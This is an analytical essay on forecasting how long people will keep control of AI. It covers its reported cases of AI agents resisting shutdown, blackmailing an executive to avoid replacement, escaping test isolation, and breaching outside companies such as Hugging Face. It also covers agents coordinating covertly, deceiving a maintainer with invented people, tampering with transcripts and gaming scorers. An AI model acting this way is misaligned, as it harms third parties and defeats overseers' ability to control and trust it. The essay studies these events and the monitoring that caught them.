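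Metaculus has a reasonable record on AI questions that have since been resolved. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* covers 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones, on which the site's forecasts clearly beat naive guesses. Most resolved questions are about nearer and narrower events than the arrival of general AI.

### Rodney Brooks marks his own predictions

Few people have left their forecasts open to checking for as long as Brooks, a roboticist who said in 2014 that malevolent AI was nothing to worry about for the next few hundred years. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he has reviewed them every January since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they have held up well but that he was "a little too optimistic" overall.

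In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers about it. He counts language models as fulfilling this prediction, since they became famous around the start of 2023 and are based on a 2017 paper. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models. A stricter judge might not have counted the prediction as correct, because language models are themselves a form of deep learning.

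Brooks was also right that driverless taxis would spread more slowly than their makers promised. He predicted that they would not operate in 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) declared this prediction correct in mid-2026, ahead of its deadline, because he expected the leading company, Waymo, to reach only about ten cities that year. He counted cars that get help from remote human operators as driverless, which made the prediction more likely to fail. He was too optimistic about a conversational agent with long-term memory, which he had expected by 2025, and about a demonstration of a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house.

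Many of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes before that year, so it is correct even if the event comes decades later or never. The scorecard is therefore good for checking whether he was too sceptical, but poor for checking whether he was sceptical enough. He also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him.

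His record supports one part of the case for long control. New machines take years to spread through streets and homes, much as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. His record gives less support to the idea that capability grows slowly, because the biggest advance of the period was in software and he did not foresee what it would be. A language model does not need new roads or robot hands, and a developer can give it access to thousands of computers in an afternoon. The scorecard does not include his claim about the next few hundred years.

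### From test scores to control

A forecast of how long people will control AI needs more than a forecast of what AI can do. If an AI system can only escape control once it has certain abilities, the probability of a loss of control over a given period is

$$P(\text{loss}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{loss} \mid \text{able})$$

Suppose an optimist thinks there is a 10% chance that such a system will exist within ten years, and a 20% chance that people would then lose control of it. The overall risk is 2%. If she has underestimated the pace of AI and the first probability should be 60%, the risk is 12%. But if good safeguards also reduce the second probability to 1%, the risk is only 0.6%, even though she was badly wrong about the pace.

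Past test scores suggest that people should allow for much faster progress than the typical expert expects, particularly in software, without assuming that every fast forecast is right. The scores provide almost no evidence about how long AI systems will stay controllable, which depends on how well the safeguards work and on whether companies use them.

Forecasts of AI risk ratings were less accurate than forecasts of test scores. In the survey covered by Epoch AI, people also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models during 2025. They put the chance of an increase at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy (which includes the ability to avoid being shut down) and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score was about 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few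 to prove much. Unlike questions about whether a model can solve a mathematics problem, these questions also depend on OpenAI's framework, and a fourth, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category.

*AI 2027* also predicted that AI models in real use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project lists this as a possible counterexample but is unsure how far it counts, because users had prompted some of the behaviour. This makes the prediction much harder to grade than one about a benchmark score.

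Short-term accuracy doesn't show who is right about the largest risks. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how well people predicted near-term events and how likely they thought the various long-term catastrophes were. The superforecasters' record, which was poor on AI tests and good elsewhere, therefore doesn't prove whether their 0.38% estimate for extinction is right or too low.

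Forecasts of control can also change what happens. If a government responds to a warning by making companies isolate their agents, and nothing goes wrong, the person who gave the warning gets a worse Brier score than someone who saw no danger. A reassuring forecast can make failures more likely if companies relax because of it. Brooks expects language models to be surrounded by mechanisms that keep them "boxed in" by 2036, and he notes that most of these do not exist yet. Whether he is right will depend partly on how many people think these mechanisms are necessary.

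Predicting no change did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Applied to AI, this rule predicts every year that people will still be in control the next year. Those predictions will all be correct until the first serious loss of control, so their accuracy will not help anyone foresee it.

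## Have AI systems stayed within their bounds so far?

AI systems have repeatedly acted outside the bounds their operators set, and in every case made public, people have been able to stop them. In the spring and summer of 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked outside computers or tried to deceive outsiders without being told to. These events contradict several predictions by people who expected AI to stay under control, but they are also far less severe than some pessimists predicted. A few of those pessimistic predictions were for dates that have long passed.

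### From tools to agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised AI safety researchers for assuming that advanced AI would act on its own. He thought it could work like a map program, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. In 2019 Drexler proposed something similar, a society served by many specialised AI services. Neither man gave a date or ruled out that somebody would build agents.

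The prediction that companies would sell AI tools rather than agents has failed. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al.) describes a sharp increase in the deployment of agents during 2025, and adds that the agent program OpenClaw and its derivatives have become the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Some agents earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. Tools still exist, and a government could still restrict agents as Aguirre wants, but nobody can now base a forecast of control on the absence of agents.

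### Would a system resist being switched off?

LeCun and Zador argued in 2019 that a machine would have no reason to fight a shutdown unless its designers gave it one. Palisade Research, an American non-profit, tested a closely related claim in 2025 by giving language models a series of easy mathematics problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that requesting the next problem would shut down its computer. It could accept this and leave the remaining problems unsolved, or interfere with the shutdown program and carry on.

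In the first tests, Palisade instructed the models to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 model still interfered in 7 of 100 runs, and in 79 of 100 when Palisade left that instruction out. Nobody had trained the model to resist. Most likely, training had rewarded it for finishing problems, which gave it a reason to stay on until it was done, like Russell's robot fetching the coffee.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the instructions were ambiguous, because they told the model both to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down. When the two researchers specified that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tried, including o3. Palisade then ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models with many wordings. Clearer instructions usually helped, but several models still sometimes interfered after being explicitly told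 not to, and the worst combination of model and wording had an interference rate of 97%. The models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where an operator normally puts standing rules.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at an invented firm. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and any conflict between the firm's goals and the model's, the models almost never blackmailed him. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced one model's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

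The scenario was contrived. The researchers had put the threat and the secret side by side in a short set of emails and left the models few other options, and they said they knew of no such case in real use. In July 2025 a group that included AISI researchers compared this kind of work to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which enthusiasts read too much into striking anecdotes. The evidence favours Anthropic against another objection, that the models were playing along with an obvious test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested.

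A contrived test can still show that something is possible, though not how often it will happen, and that is enough to refute the claim that machines will *never* resist unless someone builds them to. LeCun and Zador may still be right that machines have no drive to survive, and the events of 2026 give them some support. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often ruined their own chances of finishing their tasks in order to learn something useful to other agents.

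### The breach at Hugging Face

On 12 May 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs could not find a file it needed, so it left a note in an internal store of software packages, shared by many agents, asking for the file. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how other agents found such notes and answered them, until the store worked as a message board. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart and many of them off the internet, but by 26 May some had also got onto the internet.

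A team at OpenAI saw both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the people handling security incidents did not learn what it meant. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package store, which broke down. Staff discovered that agents had obtained administrator rights. The staff then cleaned up the system, tightened its security, and restarted cyber tests on 7 July. A new message board was running a day later.

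An outside team spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents on a message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. ExploitGym contained 898 tasks, and the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Some were probably impossible, and instead of giving up, the agents looked for ways to cheat. About 700 of the agents on the board took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

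The investigators differ slightly on the agents' motive. OpenAI mainly describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents already had the answers and were more interested in how the test's scoring program worked, because they wrongly assumed it would also check how they had got those answers. The operation did not raise the agents' scores.

The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in anyway. One paused because it had no authority to attack an outside company, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" but let the others continue, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

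Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion and that the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked the company's requests for help analysing the attack because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran a model with published parameters on its own machines.

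Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system had attacked it, but did not know whose it was. On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's own network led it to investigate, and the next day the two companies worked out that they were dealing with the same agents.

### Anthropic's and AISI's incidents

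OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been instructed to break into a fictional target and told in the prompt that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the tests.

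Each of the three organisations encountered a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, where its plan would be "NOT okay", but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. It then published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The newest model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped on its own once the evidence showed the target was real.

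AISI's case differed because it had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see what a capable attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 took the other 17, which must have been in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer still refused. AISI describes this as goal-directed deception that had been "largely theoretical" until recently. A year earlier, its own researchers had warned against reading too much into laboratory anecdotes.

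| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 in the attack | 6 of 141,006 runs, three organisations | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Time until the operator understood | 9 days after the break-in began, 55 days after agents first got onto the internet | At least 12 weeks for the earliest case | About 3 days |
| What revealed it | An internal alert, then contact with the victim | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | General security monitoring |
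| Known consequence | Credentials and some internal data taken, four private repositories copied | Credentials and live data accessed, malicious code run on 15 systems | No real-world harm found |

These rows do not measure how dangerous each organisation's models are. AISI chose a hard task and an open connection, while Anthropic searched a huge number of runs, most of which probably gave the models no chance to cause harm.

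### Did the sealed environments hold?

OpenAI had tested and validated its environment before the breach, and Anthropic assumed that its partner's environment was closed. Huang still relied on isolation in September, when he described how engineers would make AI safe. The prediction that sealed test environments would hold has proved wrong, at least for the environments companies were using in 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped by finding previously unknown weaknesses, and the environment Anthropic used was never sealed. AISI's case is not a failure of this kind, because its agents used a connection they were allowed to use and none tried to break into the institute's other systems.

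Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that with current systems, laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. A better-built environment might still contain them, but a safety case that relies on isolation now needs evidence that its particular environment can do so.

### Did the operators notice?

Many optimists expected people to see misbehaviour early and step in. Brooks thought dangerous machines would develop too gradually to take anyone by surprise, and Narayanan and Kapoor listed monitoring among their main methods of control. Misbehaviour appeared early, and staff saw some of it, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. The problem was that log entries and alerts did not reach anyone who both understood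 them and could stop the test.

By 30 July Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations that were its victims, and they had noticed nothing either. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a company with weaker monitoring than Hugging Face's, it might have taken much longer to find the connection.

OpenAI already used AI monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but did not run them on these tests, where they would probably have helped. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors after the incident using what it had learned about that behaviour, and a new kind of misbehaviour may be harder to catch.

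The records were also not fully reliable. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts to fool the scoring program. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised, though the cases found were small and obvious tests. There was far too much material for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. Copies of that model had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had lied.

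The strong form of the prediction, that operators will notice in time to prevent harm, has failed. A weaker form, that somebody will find out before the harm becomes severe, has held in all three cases, though undetected cases can't be counted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had recorded 44 cases in which leading developers' agents escaped from tests, fabricated results or did things their users did not want.

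### How people regained control

Once people understood what was happening, they acted quickly. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. OpenAI staff spent the first hours of 20 July closing 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleting 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They then blocked ExploitGym altogether. By 23 July they had shut down all known work with the research model's family and locked away its parameters, though on 29 July they found one more version still in use.

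Quick repairs did not always last. The clean-up of 5 July removed the agents' access, but they regained internet access within three days. The agents that rebuilt the message board came from a model that had trained while the old board existed, and unauthorised communication had become more common as that training went on. OpenAI could delete the messages, but by then training had built the habit into the model's parameters. On 19 July, agents from yet another model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to become administrators again.

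In some cases, luck or outsiders limited the damage. The package registry's own security system removed Mythos 5's malicious package, and a volunteer rejected the code that AISI's agent was promoting. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended more on human vigilance than on any technical barrier.

As part of its longer-term response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and moved staff to safety work. It now expects anyone who receives a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In September, OpenAI paused further work with its most capable models after another agent got past a network filter during training, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October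 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Holding back a finished product is strong evidence that people were still in charge, but it was also the third time in about three months that OpenAI had to intervene in this way.

### Catastrophes that did not arrive on time

Pessimists have also made predictions that did not come true on time. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. He expected it to be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.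 He also said he would be surprised if it happened after 2030, a date that has not yet passed.

Around 2000 Yudkowsky, then about twenty, gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and self-improving AI by about 2020. In November 2014 Elon Musk wrote that "something seriously dangerous" could happen with AI within five years, or ten at most. Ten years passed without anything most people would describe that way, but the phrase is vague enough to argue about. Musk's clearer prediction in 2020, that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years, was wrong.

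Some alarms were about misuse. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

None of these warnings of disaster by a given date has come true, and they deserve as much distrust as Brooks's forecast of a few hundred years or Simon's of twenty. But the record can't show that such warnings are always wrong, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction of extinction. Yudkowsky has made a prediction that others can check, in a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him $100 in advance, and Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not wiped out humanity by 1 January 2030.

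The pessimists predicted how systems would misbehave better than they predicted when it would happen. Russell's coffee robot example doesn't include a date, but it describes the o3 model's behaviour in Palisade's tests fairly well. The agents in ExploitGym likewise sought access, credentials and help because these were useful for a task. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

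### Mistakes that people corrected, or bounds that are failing?

The mildest interpretation is that these were laboratory accidents. The operators had removed safeguards that ordinary customers' models have. When OpenAI restored its normal instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test fell by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and is somewhat reassured that the newest model stopped on its own. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Before these events became public, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues had written that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

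Pinsent Masons reports that a few commentators even wondered whether the companies had staged the incidents to advertise their products. That is hard to believe of the largest incident, because Hugging Face announced the attack and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible.

Others see the first signs that bounds fail as AI systems become more capable. OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed and added that it might be the last one people get. A more capable agent could do more harm in the same nine days and might hide its traces better. The safeguards that reduce bad behaviour a hundredfold also have to improve as use grows. If they cut attacks from one run in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a million such runs a day would still produce ten attacks.

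It is unclear whether newer models behave worse. Anthropic's newest model acted best of its three, but AISI's results for the more recent Mythos 5 pointed strongly the other way, and OpenAI's unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. None of these was a controlled comparison. Settling the question would require giving successive models the same tasks behind the same barriers, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

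The incidents were boundary violations and not a loss of control as defined here, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. The national security survey used a looser definition. The agents acted outside anyone's effective control for nine days, so by that definition the survey's ten-year forecast may have come true within a week of the survey closing. The stricter reading is consistent with the judgement of Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues that current capabilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control", but they met in May and relied on evidence up to December 2025, so they were not assessing the summer's events.

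The judgement probably still holds, because the models behind the agents ran on machines that belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI. The agents could break into other people's computers, but they stopped when those organisations ended the runs. To keep running after that, an agent would need a copy of its own parameters and enough computing power elsewhere to run them. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for other companies' cloud accounts. Nobody has reported that the agents took the parameters, and OpenAI has since tightened access to them.
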